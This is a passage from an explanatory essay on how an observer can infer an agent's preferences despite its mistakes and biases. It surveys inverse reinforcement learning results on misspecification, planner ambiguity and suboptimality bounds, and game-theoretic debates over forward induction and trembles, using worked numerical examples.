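Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V is the difference between the two options' estimated values, RU is the difference between their uncertainties, and TU is their total uncertainty, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly a person responds to each term. If the uncertainties rise from 4 and 3 to 7 and 6, RU is still 1, but TU rises from 5 to 9.2. A directed explorer would keep the same bonus for option 1, while a random explorer would give less weight to the difference in value. Gershman fitted the model to people's choices between two options with unknown payoffs and found that RU and TU both influenced their choices.

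So a visit to D may come from curiosity, and curiosity can also affect what the person does there. Someone who has gone Left on four earlier visits knows roughly what Left yields, and may go Right to learn about it. The visit and the move that follows are then part of the same search, so the observer can't treat the first as an isolated accident and the second as an intended move that reveals the person's ranking.

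A visit is better evidence of liking when the information it provides is worth less to the person. Information is worth less when the person has few choices left in which to use it, as in Wilson and colleagues' games with one free choice, or already knows the option well. If someone keeps going back to D after many visits, and its payoffs haven't changed, they are unlikely to be looking for information.

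## What does it cost to assume the wrong kind of mistake?

People make several kinds of error at once, and no single rule describes them all. An observer who wants to infer a demonstrator's preferences from behaviour still has to choose a rule, and that choice affects how wrong the inferred preferences can be. The most extreme case is an observer who assumes nothing about how the demonstrator errs.

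### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse the case where an observer sees only an agent's behaviour and has to infer both its reward function and its planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, whether a perfect optimiser or a procedure with a hundred biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

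Suppose the observer knows that the agent in the Stay or Leave example Stays and would go Left at D. The table lists five explanations.

| Planner | Stay | Leave | Left | Right | Better option at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total payoff | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Minimises the total payoff | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Right |
| Follows a fixed script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Takes the highest immediate payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
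| Takes the lowest immediate payoff | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Right |

Watching an agent in more environments can resolve many of the ambiguities discussed so far, but it can't distinguish an agent that maximises the original payoffs from one that minimises the reversed payoffs, because the two act identically in every environment. Trembles don't help either, because all the Boltzmann choice probabilities stay the same if we reverse every payoff and change β to −β. Ninety-nine moves Left out of a hundred therefore also fit an agent that would be better off going Right but nearly always chooses wrongly.

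This ambiguity makes the agent harder to help. When the helper saw the agent Stay, the helper's worst-case expected loss at D fell from 5 to 1, but only because the helper assumed that the agent plans well. Without that assumption, the loss goes back to 5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

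### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't distinguish what they want from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. If we had that program for the true pair, we could run the planner on the reward to get the agent's behaviour, and a few more lines would turn the behaviour into a fixed script, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. These explanations are therefore never much longer than the true one. Adding two minus signs to the true pair gives the reversed pair, which is almost the same length.

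Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the script, because a realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. They reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign take very little code.

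They propose that the observer add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some such assumptions. Even a weak assumption can rule out many possibilities. Goeree and colleagues require that an agent choose better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good ones equally often. At D, this excludes the second, third and fifth rows of the table, and both remaining rows rank Left above Right.

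Another reply is to learn the planner from data. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, but concluded that the approach had serious practical difficulties.

### Biases that make behaviour more informative

If the observer knows how the agent errs, the errors can be useful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this for a range of biases. They simulated the agents because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a person, or check an inference about a person's reward without already knowing that reward.

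Chan and colleagues started with an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, and changed one part of its calculation at a time.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | The agent picks the best action only most of the time |
| Illusion of control | It exaggerates or understates how predictable outcomes are |
| Optimism or pessimism | It overweights good outcomes or bad ones |
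| Prospect | It compresses large gains and losses, and weights losses differently |
| Extremal | It cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Myopic discounting | It discounts later rewards too heavily |
| Myopic planning | It looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | It discounts steeply at first and then more slowly |

The first test used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the agent's exact bias, watched demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 moves, and calculated the probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored these probabilities by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, averaged over many demonstrations. An observer who thought all 64 equally likely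 would score 4.16, and one certain of the right answer would score 0.

With 30 moves, every bias except the prospect bias was more informative than faultless behaviour at one or more strengths. Fairly strong optimism ranked first, followed by the opposite of an illusion of control, with which an agent would treat a 90% chance as about 55%, and then Boltzmann choice with β = 10. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones. Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each bias with faultless behaviour, so their result shows only that a bias can help.

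A bias helps when it makes the agent's behaviour depend more on its reward. In the potential shaping example, the shaped payoffs are 3 for Leaving, then −2 for Left or −3 for Right at D. An agent that plans ahead still Stays, but one that looks only one step ahead Leaves for the immediate 3 and then goes Left. This short-sighted agent reaches D in every run without trembling, and its move there shows that it ranks Left above Right. Under the original payoffs it would Stay, so its behaviour distinguishes two rewards that a faultless agent's behaviour can't.

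Chan and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small grid world. An agent that planned well always walked around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. An agent that planned five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, which revealed that the reward had value.

In another task, a simulated car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed only in how much weight they gave to keeping to the car's target speed. The car planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew which.

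| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained, out of 1.386 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

When the car planned 7 steps ahead, it merged between the other two cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned 3 or 5 steps ahead, it drove off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed. Even then, the observer could only partly identify the reward. The observer learned about 0.693 nats from the 3-step planner, which is equivalent to narrowing four equally likely rewards down to two.

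A second method, which estimated the reward weights directly, also worked better with short horizons. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they have the same proportions, was 0.999 for 3 steps and 0.350 for 7. But Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true weights, so the figures don't show that it could have found them from a different starting point.

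### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann choice, the usual model, with β fixed at 10 whatever the agent's actual bias. This worsened the observer's inferences far more than any difference between the biases did. The observer could even do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations, because a wrong model can make it confident in the wrong answer. If the probability the observer assigns to the true reward falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

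Suppose the agent is short-sighted, but the observer wrongly assumes that it plans ahead. The observer knows that Staying gives a reward of 2 and Leaving gives 3. The agent Leaves in every run, so the observer concludes that the better option at D is worth at most 1, when it is really worth 2. Longer recordings make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. The observer still ranks the options at D correctly, because the move there ends the episode and both kinds of agent would choose the same option. In the grid world, a short-sighted agent went to the nearer reward because the other was beyond its horizon, and a Boltzmann observer would infer that the nearer reward could not be much smaller than the other.

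The observer didn't need a perfect model to avoid these errors. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that confused the two kinds of myopia, assuming heavy discounting when the agent was planning only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. The observer still did better than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. No people took part in these tests, and a real person would have a mixture of biases, some of them unknown. Chan and colleagues call for studies with people and suggest that demonstrators might be trained to act short-sightedly.

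### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far an agent can depart from an observer's model before the observer's conclusions go wrong. In one case, the observer knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities in every state and assumes Boltzmann choice. They prove that the learned reward then has the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The demonstrator's errors don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, so Selten's trembles also qualify if they are rare. There is no such room for departures from the model when the observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal.

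However, a learned reward can get the optimal policies right and still rank the imperfect ones incorrectly. It ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator follows Boltzmann choice exactly, although the observer's value for β can be wrong.

Suppose the payoffs at D are 1 for Left and 0.9 for Right, and the agent trembles 1% of the time at each decision. An observer who knows both payoffs at the first state and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 will infer payoffs at D of about −2.6 for Left and −7.2 for Right. The observer will still identify the best plan, which is to Stay, and to go Left if the agent ever reaches D. But if the payoff of Staying fell to 0.5, the agent would Leave, while the observer would expect it to Stay.

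The observer would also misjudge flawed plans. A plan of always Leaving and going Left is worth 1, while a plan of Staying in 40% of runs and otherwise Leaving and going Right is worth 1.34. The observer would value the first plan at −2.6 and the second at −3.5, and so would recommend the first, even though it is worse.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of such errors. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that someone who acts on the learned reward won't lose much, relative to the range of returns possible under the true reward. The table gives the paper's worst-case results for an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice.

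| What the observer gets slightly wrong | How large the error in the reward can be |
|---|---|
| β | 0 |
| The demonstrator's choice probabilities | Close to 1 |
| The discount factor γ | About 0.5 or more |
| Where actions lead | About 0.5 or more |

The second row is less alarming than it looks, because the distance ignores the scale of the rewards. At β = 1, an agent that prefers Left by 0.001 goes Left 50.025% of the time, and one that prefers Right by 0.001 goes Left 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the probabilities therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the distance counts this as the largest possible error, although the agent would lose only 0.001. Considering only large rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

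Shaping also explains the result for γ. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and the agent's discount factor is 0.98, but the observer thinks it is 0.99. Under 0.99, the agent would behave the same way if Leaving paid 990, Left paid −999 and Right paid −1,000, so the observer can't exclude these payoffs. But under the correct factor, they make Leaving and then going Left worth 990 − 0.98 × 999 = 10.98, far more than Staying. A machine that planned with the shaped payoffs and the correct discount factor would Leave, while the agent Stays. More shaping can make the error arbitrarily large.

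Mistakes about where actions lead cause a similar problem if the reward depends on where the agent ends up. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. The agent would behave the same way under both rewards on the slippery grid, but on a grid that wasn't slippery, the first would encourage moving right and the second would discourage it.

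These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may make them less severe, provided the true reward is among those that remain. For example, if the observer knows that Staying has a payoff of 2 and Leaving a payoff of 0, and the agent follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1, then mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes the estimated payoff of Left only from 1 to 0.987. This probably helps explain why Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong strength of bias often did little harm. Their observer considered only 64 rewards, all zero outside three states, which left little room for shaping.

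Even the right model isn't enough to determine what some agents value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose preferences change with time. In its example, the payoffs are −1 for a gym membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefits that follow. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a payoff t steps away by 1 + t.

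- Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0.
- After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

An agent that doesn't foresee this change buys the membership and goes home every time. Going home isn't a tremble, because the agent always does it. An observer who treated the agent's usual move in a state as its settled preference would miss that the agent had wanted to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of agents that don't discount exponentially contains too little information to identify the right optimal policy.

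### Assuming only a limit on the shortfall

Instead of assuming how a demonstrator errs, an observer can assume only a limit on how badly it does. Kim and colleagues develop this approach for groups of demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each demonstrator k, the observer supplies a bound ε_k and keeps every reward r that satisfies

(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ ε_k

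The joint feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. A new demonstrator can remove rewards from the set but never add any.

Suppose the observer knows the two payoffs at the first state. One demonstrator always Stays, with a bound of 0, so neither payoff at D exceeds 2. A second always Leaves and goes Left, with a bound of 1. The best possible return is 2, so Left must pay at least 1. Together, the two demonstrators put the payoff of Left between 1 and 2. The payoff of Right has no lower limit, but it could still be higher than Left's. The bounds do exclude an agent that minimises reversed payoffs, because it would get −2 by Staying when it could have had 0.

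Kim and colleagues also work out when a visit to new states narrows the set of possible rewards. In their framework, rewards are never negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. Suppose earlier demonstrators have visited n pairs, and a new one spends a share α of its time on pairs that none of them visited. The set must shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/n. This is because every earlier demonstrator is optimal under a reward that assigns 1/n to each old pair and zero to all others. The new demonstrator falls short by α/n under that reward, so a smaller bound excludes it.

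If the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on other pairs, its bound has to be below 0.005 to meet this condition. If it reaches those other pairs only through rare trembles and spends 0.1% of its time there, its bound has to be below 0.00005. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition is that some reward still in the set would give the new demonstrator a shortfall larger than its bound, which can happen even if it visits no new states.

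### Where likelihood and ranking methods go wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that two common methods can stay wrong in cases where the researchers' own bounds would give nearly the right answer. One of these methods, maximum-entropy IRL, treats each demonstrator as a Boltzmann agent with its own β and looks for the reward that best explains all the recordings. Suppose the only choice is between Left and Right, with rewards between 0 and 1. One good demonstrator goes Left 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, while several poor ones always go Right and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The first bound implies that Right can be better by at most about 0.01. But if maximum-entropy IRL uses a β of 5 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each poor one, five poor demonstrators are enough to make Right look better. A smaller β for the poor demonstrators would raise the number needed, and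 a β of zero would remove their influence.

In the example for ranking methods such as T-REX, the first of three options is best. One demonstrator picks the first option, two usually pick the second, and one picks the third. The observer learns, correctly, that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the last. Two of these comparisons mainly favour the second option and only one favours the first, so the method gives all the reward to the second. A comparison between the first option and the second would correct this, but the observer isn't given one. Kim and colleagues' method gets that missing information from a bound of zero on the demonstrator who picks the first option.

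Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
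|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The first test is easier because the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is therefore optimal. In the second test, no demonstrator is close to optimal, but each shows the value of a shortcut that the others never take.

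Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked whether the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the bounds method, it did so 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the bounds method also received an example of bad behaviour, a solution with "unknown" in every call, and chose the reward that best separated the demonstrators from it.

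### Who supplies the bound?

The theorems assume that the bounds never exclude a correct reward, so someone has to know roughly how well each demonstrator is doing. In the Stay or Leave example with the original payoffs, an agent that trembles 1% of the time at each decision averages a return of 1.9899, a shortfall of 0.0101. The table shows what an observer who knows the payoffs at the first state would conclude from different bounds if Right has a payoff of 0.

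| Bound supplied | Lowest possible payoff for Left |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.52 |
| 0.0101 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −8.08 |

The first bound is too small by about 0.005 and excludes the true payoff of 1. The last is too large by 0.09 and leaves the payoff of Left almost unconstrained. Small errors matter this much because the agent collects the payoff of Left in only about 1% of runs, so every 0.01 added to the bound lowers the limit on that payoff by about 1. The less often an agent visits a state, the more precisely the observer has to know the agent's overall shortfall to learn anything about that state.

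Even the exact bound doesn't determine how the agent ranks Left and Right. Payoffs of 0.98 for Left and 2 for Right satisfy it, although the agent goes Left on 99 visits out of 100. The condition uses only the agent's total return, so it ignores the pattern of moves at D, which would be evidence of the ranking under almost any model of errors.

In Kim and colleagues' framework, the observer must also express the bound as a fraction of the sum of all rewards, including those in states that nobody visits. In their experiments, they set this fraction to 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew all 20, and they report no results for other values.

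If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually, while monitoring how well the learned reward performs and how badly it violates the constraints. But a uniform reward satisfies even a bound of zero, so tightening the bounds will never empty the feasible set unless the observer adds other constraints. The observer can therefore exclude the true reward without seeing a contradiction.

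## How can an observer tell a mistake from a choice?

When an agent that usually Stays goes to D, the observer has to decide whether it meant to. So far we have assumed that most departures from the usual path are mistakes. But the agent may have gone to D because it likes what is there, in which case the observer was wrong about its preferences.

The two explanations have opposite implications for the payoffs at D. Staying has a payoff of 2, and Leaving has no payoff of its own. If a faultless planner reached D only by a slip, the earlier upper limit still holds, and neither payoff there exceeds 2. If it went there on purpose, at least one of the payoffs must be 2 or more. If it then goes Left, it prefers Left to Right in both cases, but the payoff from Left is at most 2 if it reached D by mistake and at least 2 if it chose to go there.

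Game theorists have argued about the same problem since the 1980s, usually with the help of one small game.

### A battle of the sexes with an outside option

Ann first chooses between Out and In. Out ends the game and gives her and Bob 2 each. If she chooses In, she and Bob each pick a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's payoff first. The names and payoffs come from *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022).

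| After In | Bob picks Bach | Bob picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Ann goes In and both players pick Bach. In another, both would pick Stravinsky if Ann went In, so she stays Out and gets 2. Suppose everyone expects the second equilibrium, but Ann goes In anyway.

If In was a tremble, Bob learns nothing from it about Ann's next move. He can suppose, as van Damme puts it, that Ann suffered "a sudden stroke of irrationality" and has now recovered. She will then follow the original plan and pick Stravinsky, so Bob should too. This equilibrium is sequential and perfect, and it also meets Myerson's stricter condition. As long as Bob picks Stravinsky, Ann gets 1 from going In and picking Stravinsky, and 0 from going In and picking Bach. Picking Bach is therefore the worse mistake, and Myerson's condition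 requires it to be much rarer.

If Ann chose In deliberately, she must expect to get 3, because she gave up a certain 2. Picking Stravinsky could never get her more than 1, so she must intend to pick Bach, and Bob should pick it too. If Ann foresees this, she goes In, and the equilibrium in which she stays Out no longer holds. Theorists call this reasoning forward induction. An observer using it interprets an unexpected action as part of a sensible plan whenever such a plan exists, whereas one using backward induction considers only what remains of the game.

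### The case for reading In as a choice

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) list three conditions that a theory of rational play seems to need: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. They define sets of equilibria that satisfy all three, and prove that every game has at least one such set.

Iterated dominance means removing strategies that a player has no reason to use, then repeating this with the strategies that are left. Going In and picking Stravinsky is worse for Ann than Out whatever Bob does, so we remove it. Bob then has no reason to pick Stravinsky, since it never gives him more than Bach and gives him less if Ann goes In. Once we remove that too, Ann compares 3 from In with 2 from Out.

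Invariance means that the solution should not change if we give a name to something a player could already do. Suppose we name one such option Mix, in which Ann rolls a die, goes Out with probability 2/3, and otherwise goes In and picks Bach. If Bob picks Stravinsky, Mix pays Ann 1.33 on average, compared with 1 for going In and picking Stravinsky. Under Myerson's condition with ε = 0.01, Mix must now be at least a hundred times as likely as that plan. Ann goes In and picks Bach a third of the time under Mix, so if Bob sees In, the odds are at least 33 to 1 that she will pick Bach, and he should pick it too. The equilibrium with Out is therefore no longer proper, although it was before we named Mix.

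Wolitzky (2024) makes this point with a similar game in *Lecture 2*. *On Forward Induction* proves more generally that, in two-player games, invariance and a form of backward induction together imply forward induction. The argument is strong because it doesn't assume that Ann is trying to tell Bob anything. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept that merely describing Ann's options differently can change what a rational Bob does.

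### The case for reading In as a mistake

Ann gains from going In only if Bob takes it as deliberate. If he treats it as a slip, he picks Stravinsky, and she gets at most 1. If Ann knows this, she stays Out unless she slips, so Bob is right to treat In as a slip. Forward induction, which treats In as deliberate, is self-confirming in the same way, because Ann gains by going In on purpose if she knows Bob will read it that way. So we can't rule out either reading by looking at how Ann and Bob would behave.

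The inference from In to Bach is also fragile. Suppose that after In, Ann and Bob would both see a coin toss and pick Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, In gives Ann 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on average, so she can sensibly go In and still pick Stravinsky 40% of the time. Real people have many such signals to coordinate on, and an observer may not know which ones they use.

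Forward induction can also lead to conclusions that are hard to believe. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions*, show that a player can sometimes get the outcome she wants merely because she could have wasted some money. Wolitzky's example uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob picks Bach | Bob picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Bach | 9, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Ann picks Stravinsky | 4, 0 | 6, 9 |

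Before they choose, Ann may burn 2.5 in front of Bob. The argument goes as follows:

1. Ann would never burn the money and then pick Stravinsky, because that pays at most 3.5, and picking Stravinsky without burning anything pays at least 4.
2. If she burns the money, Bob therefore expects Bach and picks it, which leaves Ann with 6.5.
3. Ann would then never keep the money and pick Stravinsky, because that pays at most 6.
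4. If she keeps the money, Bob therefore expects Bach again, and Ann gets 9.

Ann behaves ordinarily by not burning money, yet Bob is supposed to infer what she plans from this because she could have burned some. Wolitzky notes that this result depends on the order in which we remove strategies.

Even supporters of forward induction have found it hard to define. Van Damme (1989), in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*, argues that Kohlberg and Mertens's stability concept, which itself relies on mistakes, doesn't fully capture the idea. Behavioral evidence is also mixed. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993) reports an experiment in which one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. This option changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction. Part of the effect arose because only one player had the option,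 which made that player's preferred outcome stand out.

### When the payoffs are slightly in doubt

Both sides of this dispute take Ann's payoffs as given. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) asked what happens if the theorist knows the rules of a game but is not quite certain of the payoffs, and the players may not be certain of them either.

This can matter a lot, as in Rasmusen's example of a monopolist that threatens to answer a firm's entry with a price war, which would pay the monopolist 0 instead of 50. Suppose that in one case in a thousand the war would pay the monopolist 60 and the firm 10, and that only the firm knows which case it is in. If the firm enters only in the unusual case, the monopolist can infer from its entry that a war is now the better reply. In the ordinary case the firm would lose 10 by entering, so it stays out.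 The threat is therefore credible again, however rare the unusual case is.

To state the result in general, Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine consider games with the same rules as the original but several possible versions of the payoffs. The chance that the payoffs are almost exactly the original ones approaches 1, and the unusual payoffs stay within fixed limits. An equilibrium is near strict if it is the limit of equilibria of such games in which every player would definitely lose by changing strategy. The condition is demanding, since strict equilibria pass all the standard refinements. For equilibria in which nobody randomises, which ones are near strict depends on what the players may know:

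| What players may know about payoffs | Equilibria that are near strict |
|---|---|
| A player may know more about another's payoffs than the other does | Every Nash equilibrium |
| Each player knows their own payoffs and learns nothing from them about anyone else's | Those that survive independent trembles in whole plans |
| Each player knows their own payoffs, which may be correlated with other players' | Those that survive trembles in whole plans, even if different players' trembles are correlated |

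The last two rows also include equilibria that would survive such trembles after an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs.

The monopolist's threat can be credible only in the first row's case. If the monopolist knows its own payoffs, it learns nothing about them from the firm's entry, and it shares the market. But the second row's case still allows equilibria that subgame perfection excludes. When a departure comes from unusual preferences, those preferences also influence the player's next move, as a wrong plan would.

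In the game with Ann and Bob, the result depends on which unusual preferences are possible. Suppose a few Anns love Stravinsky so much that they would go In and pick it whatever Bob did, and a few others feel the same about Bach. If ordinary Anns stay Out, Bob meets only these enthusiasts after In. If more than a quarter of them love Stravinsky, Bob does better to pick Stravinsky, and ordinary Anns are right to stay Out. If they all love Bach, Bob picks Bach, and ordinary Anns do better to go In as well. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs*, use Out as an example of an outcome that does not survive every small doubt about the players' preferences. They also prove that almost every finite game has at least one outcome that survives them all.

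That guarantee covers only what the players are seen to do, not what they would do in other situations. In another of their examples, the first player can end the game, which pays each player 2, or pass. If the first player passes, the second can be selfish, which pays each of them 1, or generous, which pays the first player 3 and the second 0. If both players are sure of these payoffs, the second would be selfish, so the first ends the game. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that they are in a different version, where the first player always gains by passing and the second gets 2 from being generous and 1 from being selfish. Only the first player knows which version they are in.

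In an equilibrium of this new game, an ordinary first player still ends the game about 99% of the time. But the second player can't tell whether a first player who passes is ordinary or unusual, and is now generous half the time. This remains true as the chance that the first player is unusual shrinks towards zero. An observer would see almost no change in how games usually go, even though the second player now behaves very differently when the first player passes.

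### Reasoning with fewer assumptions

These results all assume equilibrium, in which players correctly predict one another's strategies. *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) extends the analysis to players who are rational but may predict wrongly. It distinguishes weakly dominated strategies from strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. If everyone knows the payoffs for certain, a theorist might keep removing weakly dominated strategies until none are left.

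Suppose instead that each player knows their own payoffs and is almost sure of everyone else's. Dekel and Fudenberg prove that the theorist can then justify only one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. Any strategies that survive this shorter procedure are the limit of strategies that survive the longer one in some sequence of games in which the players' doubts about payoffs disappear.

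This stops forward induction halfway in the game with Ann and Bob. The first round removes Ann's plan to go In and pick Stravinsky. Bob's choice of Stravinsky is then only weakly dominated, because his choice makes no difference when Ann goes Out. So Stravinsky remains possible for Bob, and Out remains possible for Ann. The burning-money argument stops at the same point, because nothing else is strictly dominated once we have removed the plan to burn the money and pick Stravinsky.

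If two people play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies rules out cooperation in every round, but Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure allows some cooperation before the end if the game is long enough. An observer who was sure of the payoffs might count this cooperation as a mistake, even though each player was responding sensibly to what they expected the other to do.

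### What this means for someone who doesn't know the payoffs

Theorists can treat doubts about the payoffs as small, but an observer trying to learn the payoffs can't dismiss an explanation just because it requires unusual payoffs. For instance, if Ann goes In and picks Stravinsky, her moves are easy to explain as two separate decisions, in which she went In by mistake and then followed her original plan. An observer who insists that both moves were deliberate has to conclude that Stravinsky can give her a payoff of at least 2.

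*Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) proves that, in games where everyone moves at once, adding independent doubts about payoffs is equivalent to adding Selten's trembles. Suppose one player picks the wrong action 1% of the time by mistake, and another has a 1% chance of actually preferring that action. Their opponents face the same odds, so a theorist can work out how to play against either player without knowing which is which. But an observer who wants to learn what the players value has to tell them apart, and can't do that from a single move.

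### How repetition helps

A slip and a lasting preference lead to different behaviour the next time. Suppose the observer starts with a 2% belief that the agent always prefers to Leave and a 98% belief that it always prefers to Stay. Whatever it prefers, it does the opposite by mistake in 1% of runs. If it Leaves in the first run, the probability that it prefers to Leave becomes

(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67

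One departure has raised the observer's belief from 2% to about 67%. The next run or two will usually settle the matter.

| What the observer has seen | Probability that the agent prefers to Leave |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| Leave | 67% |
| Leave, Leave | 99.5% |
| Leave, Stay | 2% |
| Leave, Stay, Stay | 0.02% |

A single Stay after a Leave returns the observer's belief to where it started, because the two moves are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. If agents that preferred to Leave never made mistakes, one Stay would rule out that preference. A Leave after ten Stays is almost certainly not a sign of a lasting preference for Leaving, since an agent with that preference would have had to make ten mistakes in a row.

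The result depends heavily on how common mistakes are. With an error rate of 10%, the first departure would raise the belief only to 16%, but with a rate of 0.1% it would raise it to 95%. The more careful the agent is, the more likely it is that a departure was intended. If errors became ever rarer while the 2% doubt stayed the same, a single departure would become nearly conclusive evidence of a preference. Someone who still treats departures as trembles in Selten's limit therefore assumes that doubts about the payoffs disappear even faster than mistakes do. Wolitzky similarly points out that the stronger refinements implicitly treat early departures as random trembles rather than signs of unusual preferences.

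### Reasons that apply only once

Repetition works in this calculation because the preference lasts. It can't separate a slip from a good reason that applies only on one occasion.

Suppose that at D the agent normally gets 0 for Left and 1 for Right, so it prefers to Stay. But in 0.5% of runs, something the observer can't see makes Left worth 5 for that run only, and the agent Leaves on purpose to get it. It also Leaves by mistake in 1% of runs. The observer can learn that the agent Leaves in about 1.5% of runs, but not that a third of those departures are deliberate. Watching the agent Stay a thousand more times would not change the odds that a given departure was deliberate, because both explanations predict that it will Stay.

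The moves at D can also mislead the observer. In 10,000 runs, the agent goes Right after about 100 slips and Left on about 50 deliberate visits. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would infer a gap of about 0.7 in favour of Right, not far from the true gap of 1. But if the special occasions were three times as common, the agent would go Left about 150 times and Right about 100 times, and the observer would get the ranking wrong. If a helper relied on this ranking to send the agent Left after an ordinary slip, the agent would lose 1 each time, and more runs would only make the helper more confident in the ranking.

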